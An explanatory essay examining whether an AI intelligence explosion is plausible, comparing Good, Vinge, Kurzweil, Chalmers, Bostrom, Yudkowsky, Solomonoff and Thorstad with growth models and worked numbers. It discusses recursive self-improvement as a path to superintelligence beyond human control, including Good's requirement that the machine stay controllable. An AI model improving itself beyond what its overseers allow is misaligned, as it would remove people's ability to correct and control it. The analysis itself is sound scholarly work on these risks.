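# The technological singularity: is an intelligence explosion plausible, and would it produce a collective mind?

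## What the singularity and the intelligence explosion mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes the world beyond what people can foresee or control. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will bring it about through an intelligence explosion. This is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, driven by AI systems improving AI systems. The result would be superintelligence, a single or collective system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

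The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that this usually happens because the function goes to infinity. For example, 1/x grows without limit as a positive x shrinks toward zero, and it has no value at zero. Writers on technology use the word for at least three different ideas, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

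### Three ideas under one name

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses "singularity" for accelerating technology in general. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that progress speeds up because people build each generation of tools with the previous one. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Then a new method takes over and the overall climb continues. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. On this account the singularity is the steep part of a very long curve, and its date can be predicted. Kurzweil's dates are 2029 for an AI that can do everything a person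 can, and 2045 for the singularity. The argument is weakest where it relies on new methods taking over from old ones, because Kurzweil counts only five methods in the history of computing, and four handovers are little evidence for a law.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw the singularity as a limit on foresight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge quoted an earlier use of the word by the mathematician John von Neumann, but thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's singularity depends on the arrival of minds greater than ours, which he said he would be surprised to see before 2005 or after 2030. Chess shows why such minds would be hard to predict, since anyone who could say where a much stronger player will move would already be that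 strong. This is a good argument that we couldn't predict individual moves, but a weaker argument that we couldn't predict anything, because a beginner who cannot guess a single move of a chess computer can still safely predict that the computer will win.

The remaining idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and so on. This feedback loop does not depend on a century-long trend or require the future to be unknowable.

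Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, drew this three-way distinction in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He observed that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another, while the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who thinks nobody can see past that arrival. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's loop, because minds running at the speed of transistors should push progress well off the old trend. Kurzweil rejects Vinge's horizon and thinks people can already say meaningful things about life beyond it.

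The term is still ambiguous. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim in Kurzweil's sense, and it could be true even if Good's loop is weak or absent. Most of the serious dispute is about Good's loop, which is also the idea that measurements can most directly support or undermine, because it is a claim about cause and effect within AI research.

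### The claims inside the loop

People who argue about an intelligence explosion often argue about different parts of it. At least five claims are bundled together:

- AI speeds up AI research.
- The speed-up feeds itself: the better AI that results speeds up research further.
- Growth becomes super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising.
- Growth carries AI far past human level before anything stops it.
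- The result is one dominant system, or else it is many.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual term for a loop in which people use AI to build better AI, then use the better AI in the same way. The term covers both partial and full automation. A tool can speed up research without starting this loop. If AI made every laboratory twice as fast and then never improved on that factor, thirty years of work would take fifteen, with no further speedup.

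A loop can also exist and still die out. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further events each event sets off. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, on average, to half an improvement of similar size. One improvement then yields 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two in all. If the average is 0.9, the total rises to ten but is still finite. If it is 1.1, the chain keeps growing, and fifty rounds later a single improvement has led to more than a hundred in that round alone. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that the average would exceed one. His comparison clarifies the claim but gives no reason to think that the average is above or below one.

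Even a number above one doesn't determine how fast AI improves. The speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one full cycle takes, from an AI system to the improved successor it helped to build. If each cycle takes a year and makes AI 10 per cent better, the result is ordinary exponential growth, like money at compound interest. If better AI also shortens the work, so that each cycle takes 1/1.1 as long as the one before, the times add up to 1 + 0.91 + 0.83 + …, and an unlimited number of cycles fits into eleven years. Shorter cycles can therefore be the only difference between exponential growth and an explosion.

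The speed of growth does not determine how far it goes. A super-exponential burst might stop at three times human ability, while ordinary exponential growth might exceed human ability by a factor of thousands after a century. Neither the speed nor the extent of growth determines whether the growing ability belongs to one machine or to a million.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*: AI improves software, AI improves chip designs, and AI improves chip production. Forethought expects the software loop to close first, because training a new model takes less time than any other step, and the production loop to close last, because it requires building factories. A software-driven explosion would need only better algorithms, data and training methods, with the stock of chips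 roughly fixed. If better software isn't enough, adding improvements in chip design and production could still produce a slower explosion.

### Growth that runs to infinity

The different growth types come out of one small equation. Let *A* stand for the level of technology, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^*p*

where *c* is a constant and the exponent *p* measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. With *p* = 0 there is no feedback, and growth is linear: the same amount every year. With *p* = 1 growth is exponential, the same percentage every year. With any *p* above 1 the percentage itself rises as *A* rises, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. That is singular growth. The simplest case is *p* = 2, which gives the hyperbola *A* = 1/(1 − *ct*) for a quantity that starts at 1.

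The table compares these with a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate also rises, but on a fixed schedule. Here that rate grows by 10 per cent a year. All four columns start at 1 and grow at first at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
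| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no value |
| 11 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 7.42 | −10.00 |

In year 2 the four values lie within 5 per cent of each other, so slightly noisy data could fit any of the curves. By year 9 the value depends mainly on which curve is chosen. The evidence that would distinguish the curves arrives late, which is a difficulty for the whole subject.

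The last two rows show why it is a mistake to read a singular equation as a forecast of infinity. The hyperbolic formula divides by zero in year 10 and gives minus ten in year 11. The amount of technology can't be negative, so the formula no longer describes anything, and some assumption behind it must have failed before year 10.

Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential. In his model, computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Adding a computing budget that also grows exponentially makes the growth double exponential. (The closing formula in his essay has *t*² in the exponent, which is slower than a double exponential, but his starting equations and his fit to the twentieth-century data both give a double exponential.) In that fit, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to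 a little over one year in 2000. It keeps falling but never reaches zero, which is why Kurzweil can say that growth rates "remain finite" and that, mathematically, there is no rupture.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally, with one doubling taking fourteen years, the next seven, and so on. If doubling times halved each time, infinitely many doublings would take only 28 years. But that growth is hyperbolic, and Bess's objection applies to the rough verbal version of Kurzweil's law, not to the equations.

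A population model from 1960 shows how a singular equation fails in practice. Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics expert, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted 24 estimates of world population, spread over two thousand years, to a curve very close to a hyperbola. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts their reasoning that humans communicate and form coalitions to solve problems, so a larger population might grow faster. In their best fit, the exponent *p* was almost exactly 2 and population went to infinity in November 2026. The equation did remarkably well until around 1993, when the real population began to fall behind because people were having fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. For the start of 2026, the fitted formula gives about 205 billion people, some 25 times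 the true number.

The population extrapolation failed despite fitting two thousand years of data, because technological progress stopped increasing population growth, even though more people still produced more technology. Anyone who expects singular growth in AI has to show that the matching link, from better AI to faster research, will hold, and a curve fitted to the past cannot show that. Skeptics should be cautious too, because we cannot infer how much will change before an equation breaks down from the fact that it must break down somewhere. World population still grew to more than two and a half times its 1960 level.

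### Fast minds, better minds and many minds

"Far past human level" can also mean several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, roughly as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

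Vinge had already made part of this distinction. He called faster thinking alone "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He evidently thought not. In principle, a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work through any computer program step by step, including that of a superior mind, so one could argue that higher quality is only greater speed. But the work would take so long that this makes little practical difference. Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually do what the others can, because it could build them.

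*Superintelligence 5* suggests that the collective form may be a means of getting speed or quality rather than a separate kind of intelligence. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Groups also have to divide the task and spend effort communicating. On this reasoning, a fast enough single mind can do whatever a group can. But this assumes that the faster mind is available. Where extra speed is hard to get and extra members are easy to add, a group may be the only option.

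Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, close links between people and machines, biological enhancement, and large computer networks that, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. He thought the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

His examples mix collective intelligence with collective minds. He wanted software that would make human teams more effective than their individual members, and he credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, with keeping the computer systems of the day running. Both are cases of collective intelligence, in which a group achieves what its best member could not achieve alone. A network that wakes up would be a collective mind, meaning a group that is itself a single agent or thinker. An aircraft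 manufacturer has collective intelligence, since no employee could design and build an airliner alone, but its success doesn't show whether the company has beliefs or desires of its own, in addition to those of its employees. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce vast collective intelligence without creating a collective mind.

### The three positions

People who think an explosion is likely argue that once AI systems do AI research, each improvement will speed up the next enough to take AI far beyond human ability. Sceptics argue that this feedback loop would die out or never start, because further progress becomes harder or has to wait for things that thinking alone cannot supply. A third group, including James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argues that an explosion would take place in societies of people and AI systems and would not produce a single superintelligent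 mind.

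## The argument that machines designing better machines would lead to an explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) sets out the original argument in three sentences. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design even better ones. He concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

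Good added a condition that later writers often leave out, though Vinge quotes it in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wanted it built soon, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on it. Most of the paper is about how the brain stores meanings and memories, because he believed that anyone designing such a machine would first need to understand the human brain, human thought or both.

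### What Good left unstated

Good's argument has a small gap. A machine that beats every human designer can design better machines than humans can, but his argument requires it to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is at most as good as the best machine people can design. The machine is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself.

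That gives one step, but an explosion needs many, and Good's three sentences leave out the conditions that would guarantee them. First, each new machine must be able to improve on itself as the first did. Second, the gains must be large enough, because an endless series of better machines could still approach a limit just above the first one's ability. Third, the designer must not run short of chips, electricity, experimental results, time or anything else it needs, but Good's argument mentions only its intelligence. Later versions differ mainly in which of these gaps they try to fill.

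### Researchers who run on the machines they improve

Speed offers the simplest numerical example. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years that the designers spend thinking, and that the designers are AI systems running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of thinking in one calendar year, and the two after that in six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, and the number of doublings within those four years has no limit. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, though the series itself comes from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. (If the designers use every small gain at once instead of waiting for a full doubling, growth follows the hyperbola from the *p* = 2 case, and speed reaches infinity after 2.9 years.)

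In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modelled growth in the number of researchers rather than their speed. He started from a trend in which the cost of computing halved every four years, and assumed that the pace of this trend was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

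Let *N* be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with *N* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *s* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

d*N*/d*t* = *s* · *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* · *N*

where *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes the cost halve every four years if *N* stays at 1. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Combining the two gives

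d*N*/d*t* = *s* + *A*(*N*² − 1)/2

The *N*² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so *N* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, a second community as large as the human one. It would take 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth. (An exact solution gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

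He also estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, roughly matching the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion. If the cost kept halving at a steady rate, it would fall to 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later.

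Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations break down. He identified the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. But he still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. According to his equation, the community less than doubles in the first five years and is about 12 times its original size after ten. It reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point, when the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks. Hundredfold growth within the 11 years therefore requires the equations to hold almost until the infinity point.

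The model also assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. Solomonoff thought this might be too cautious. In an afterword, he argued that one large machine would outperform many separate researchers with the same total computing power, because its parts could share information in full detail, while people have to compress their ideas into speech. He gave no measurements to support this, and the assumption could instead be too optimistic, since researchers can duplicate one another's work.

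### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's passage into a formal argument so that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

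1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most believers in a singularity expect. Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters".

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. Neither argument establishes when this will happen, but in 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half and said he would be surprised to see it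 within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods of producing intelligence offer no obvious way to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction is one, since parents cannot make their child cleverer by improving how they reproduce. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may be another, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. But if a program learns, people can usually improve its learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers calls such methods extendible, and expects that people will either reach AI by an extendible method or soon use their AI to find one.

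The third premise introduces Good's feedback loop. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, and that each machine builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The 49th successor is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10 per cent leads only to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. None of the 27 authors who commented on his paper for a special journal issue focused on it, which Chalmers said in 2012 had mildly disappointed him.

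Chalmers's case for the thesis is fairly thin. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. He also compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. But one great inventor is weak evidence about the average return on a small gain in ability, and Turing was working on problems that nobody had yet studied closely. Chalmers has a better reply to the worry that no such thesis could hold for ever. It only needs to hold in a single family of systems, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

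The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If intelligence has no natural unit, "10 per cent more intelligent" has no fixed meaning, and Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. He therefore restates it without referring to intelligence. The new version requires some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can create still better programmers. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as doing science. This second requirement may not be met, because programs could become extraordinarily good at writing programs without becoming much better at medicine or diplomacy.

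Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers includes disasters, resource shortages, a lack of interest in building successors, and deliberate prevention. He thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, since people may decide against building such machines, and the machines may decide that successors are not in their interest. When he raised the idea of a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

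Each of Chalmers's three premises makes an exception for shortages. He observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something such as energy, and someone who expects an AI explosion to stop this way can still accept all three premises. Chalmers thinks that energy will last for many generations of AI+, but this is a separate claim that the premises don't support.

### Effort divided by difficulty

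Bostrom's *Superintelligence* replaces the chain of machines with a rate. Intelligence improves at a speed equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. With *I* for intelligence, *O* for optimisation power and *K* for recalcitrance, this is

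d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*K*

While people do all the work, *O* doesn't depend on *I*, and a constant team facing constant recalcitrance produces steady, linear improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the simplest assumption is that *O* is proportional to *I*, so a system twice as intelligent puts in twice as much effective effort.

If *K* stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, so growth is exponential. If *K* falls as the system improves, growth is faster. For example, if *K* halves whenever *I* doubles, the rate is proportional to *I*² and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in the series that adds up to four years. If *K* instead doubles whenever *I* doubles, the two effects cancel. Improvement is linear again, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, even though the system is improving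 itself.

Constant recalcitrance is therefore a boundary, matching *p* = 1 in the general growth equation. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to any positive power of *I*, however small, growth is slower than exponential. If it falls in inverse proportion to such a power, growth is singular. Rewriting the loop this way clarifies what people disagree about, but it doesn't establish how recalcitrance behaves. The result also still depends on the units of *I*, which Bostrom gives no way to measure. If ability doubles every year, a scale that adds one point per doubling would show linear growth.

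Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance include two kinds of "overhang", or existing resources that a new system could use at once: plentiful computer hardware and the huge stock of human writing. A critique in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a later part of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that these are one-off gains and that AI developers have probably used up both. The critique concludes that the case for fast growth has to rest on a huge rise in optimisation power. People would first put great effort into a promising project until the system could drive most of its own improvement. This account is coherent, but the system's self-improvement would lead to fast growth only if recalcitrance didn't rise as quickly as the effort applied.

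### What the evolution of the human brain suggests

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence on how much more capable a mind becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment and set out three possible answers.

Yudkowsky's pessimistic scenario is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so improvement may grow only as the logarithm of effort. Suppose 1,000 units of effort produce an improvement of 3, the base-10 logarithm of 1,000. Adding those 3 units to the effort raises the improvement to 3.0013, and further rounds barely change it. His middle scenario is "intelligence combustion", in which AI joins the world economy and raises its growth rate without any sudden break. The last is a full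 explosion, in which the returns are large and come quickly.

Yudkowsky extended his chain-reaction comparison to show why speed matters, using the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the comparison, an AI system that improves its own code is like the immediate neutrons, and one that must wait for a new chip factory is like the delayed ones. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system to prefer quick returns even when they are small. An investment that pays 0.1 per cent an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared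 with 100-fold for one that pays a hundredfold once a year. How short the time between improvements could be is a separate empirical question.

Yudkowsky used the human fossil record to estimate the size of the returns. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains for millions of years by the same blind method, keeping mutations that helped. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed dramatically. But going from *Australopithecus*, which was more ape-like, to *Homo erectus* did not take a tenth of the time it took to go from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Brain size grew linearly or somewhat faster over the period.

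He also uses the growth of the brain as evidence. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, the brain could have shrunk to save energy while thinking just as well. Over the long run it grew instead. Extra brain tissue must therefore have produced extra thinking that helped survival and reproduction more than the added energy use hurt them.

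One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger as our ancestors came to compete more with their wits. Steady progress could then hide falling returns, because each gain took stronger selection than the last. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did become stronger, but argues that there is a limit to how much this can explain. Under the standard mathematics of evolution, a mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction *f* has a probability of about 2*f* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(population)/*f* generations to do it. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading, and needs some 770 generations in a population of 100,000. Mutations with much smaller advantages almost always disappear. If new brain mutations had come to bring very little benefit, brain evolution would have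 nearly stopped, and it didn't. He allows a partial exception for mate choice. If people chose mates for seeming even slightly cleverer, small gains in intelligence would have led to disproportionately more offspring, and the returns would look larger in the record than they were.

Finally, Yudkowsky adds the feedback loop back into the argument. Natural selection improved brains from outside, and its power to do so didn't grow as brains improved. If that constant pressure produced steady gains, then a mind that improves itself, and gets better at doing so with each gain, should improve at an accelerating rate. He expects most self-improving systems either to get stuck for lack of ability, as all the systems of 2013 did, or to get past that point and improve rapidly.

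The fossil evidence counts against the strong sceptical claim that every equal step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since brains grew fourfold on the way to humans rather than a hundredfold. The evidence supports an explosion much less directly. Skulls and stone tools are rough measures of intelligence, as Yudkowsky admits, and the record comes from a single lineage. It also ends at human level, while the dispute is about what happens above that level. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows of a reason for the difficulty to jump at exactly that point, and that engineers with foresight should make progress more easily than blind selection did. Both replies are reasonable, but they are about what to expect in the absence of evidence. The fossil record doesn't settle whether a program can improve AI faster than improvement gets harder.

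### The premise that carries the weight

Each version of the argument rests on a slightly different assumption. Good's requires that the design step can repeat without the gains shrinking away. Solomonoff's requires that the cost of computing keeps falling in proportion to the number of researchers, however quickly new hardware would have to appear. Chalmers's depends on the proportionality thesis, Bostrom's on recalcitrance not rising too fast, and Yudkowsky's on programmers being able to get the returns that evolution got from better brains. Apart from Solomonoff's concern about hardware, these are close to a single premise, that ability must grow at least as fast as the difficulty of increasing it. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes these growth assumptions in Chalmers and Bostrom.

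By 2026 the argument had narrowed to the automation of AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* connects Good's idea to AI systems that increasingly build their own successors, and lists early, partial examples: AI that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to build Good's machine first. Yudkowsky had already said that an explosion would need far less than Good's starting point, and Chalmers had noted that the loop could in principle start below human level, from any system able to improve AI.

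The narrower argument is easier to test, because people can measure how much AI contributes to AI research and how much progress results. It also makes Chalmers's second requirement more important. Good defined his machine as better than people at all intellectual work, so its successors could be expected to excel at all of it too. A system that excels at AI research might produce successors that are no better at other work, and the explosion would then be limited to AI research.

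## The sceptics' case against an explosion

A sceptic can reject the argument for an explosion while accepting that machines may one day match people. The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI systems may approach the human level. He disputes the growth that believers expect afterwards, calling their assumptions about it "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the version that *Philosophical Studies* later published. The second word fits his argument better, because he leaves an explosion physically possible and tries to show that nobody has given good reasons to expect one.

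He has five reasons for doubt:

- Sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy discoveries.
- A single step that resists speeding up can hold back the whole process.
- Finite resources and physical laws slow rapid growth.
- Intelligence has grown far more slowly than the hardware behind it.

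### The burden of proof

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Part of the improbability is the speed required. Intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

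Growth would also have to stay fast for a long time, because some believers have in mind a machine a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Thorstad's example of rapid growth that doesn't last is world population, which the United Nations projected in 2019 would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He therefore wants a reason to think AI's improvement will keep accelerating, as well as evidence that it is accelerating today.

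This demand is fair, but it applies more strongly to some claims than to others. Thorstad considers sustained exponential growth extraordinary, yet his own figures include an example. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, doubling about 25 times in 50 years. This growth didn't feed itself, because the industry sustained it by putting more and more money and people into research. It does show that a technology can grow exponentially by a factor of 33 million. A percentage growth rate that kept rising over a similar range would be much stranger, and people who predict one need much better evidence. Chalmers's premises need less evidence because they allow decades for each step.

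### Fast hardware, slow performance

Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than processing speed and memory. If it rose in proportion to them, past hardware trends would be enough to make it grow exponentially. He relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

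With a relationship like that, exponential growth in ability requires enormous increases in computing. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds one point of ability. Going from 10 points to 20 then takes ten billion times as much computing. The next doubling, from 20 points to 40, multiplies the computing needed by ten billion times ten billion.

Thorstad adds that if intelligence had risen in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. He thinks anyone who accepts this should explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why a rise in it would bring a matching rise in the ability to design AI.

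The sceptics' argument from hardware returns loses only a little force if the feedback loop runs on better software, as in the version people now discuss. Better algorithms mostly let a developer get more out of the same chips, which is much like having more chips. If ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, it will also rise slowly with that kind of efficiency. Believers in an explosion would have a better answer in algorithms that give a system an entirely new ability.

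### Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person comes from the beginning of computing, so it cannot show that returns stay high later. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could replace "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, but then the gap between Turing and an average person no longer looks small, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any design ability.

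Bostrom suggests that developers could quickly tidy up the first computer copy of a human brain, give an AI system far more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but doubts that it would carry a system to superintelligence. He argues, for example, that humanity already has the whole Library of Congress, and that it has increased our abilities only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that a system might improve rapidly once it could apply general reasoning to itself. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen.

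That leaves Bostrom's argument that recalcitrance (*K*), the resistance to improvement, would fall as AI got better. He supposes that a system's capacity (*I*) has been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort (*O*). In his equation, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*K*, this means that *K* falls in proportion to 1/*I*, which leads to hyperbolic growth once the system does most of the work of improving itself. Thorstad replies that the history of computing fits neither assumption. More transistors did not bring proportionally more intelligence, and effort was far from constant. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

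The point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more *unit* of improvement, while Thorstad's figure is the effort needed for one more *doubling*. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over those years, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If transistors measured intelligence, *K* would have fallen roughly as 1/*I*^0.8, and Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of about 1.8. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on his other point, that doubling the number of transistors falls far short of doubling intelligence. Whether that is true depends on how one measures intelligence.

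### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Chess shows how much the measure matters. A player's Elo rating, as Forethought explains, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 400 points every ten years while its opponent stays the same. Ignoring draws, its results would be:

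| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same program, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning rise exponentially and the share of games won levels off. So the linear gains in chess and Go that Thorstad cites don't show by themselves that progress was slow. He asked for a plausible measure with consistent exponential growth and wrote that nobody had supplied one. The odds of winning would qualify, and so would the time horizon used by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. This is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. Forethought describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster, but warns that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a system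 was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test.

If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Switching between Elo and odds therefore can't create or remove singular growth. This doesn't hold when one of the measures has a ceiling. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes could go to infinity on the day its share of correct answers reached 100 per cent, without anything strange happening. Hardly anyone expects a real system to reach infinity, so the argument about logarithms can't settle how fast AI will improve in practice.

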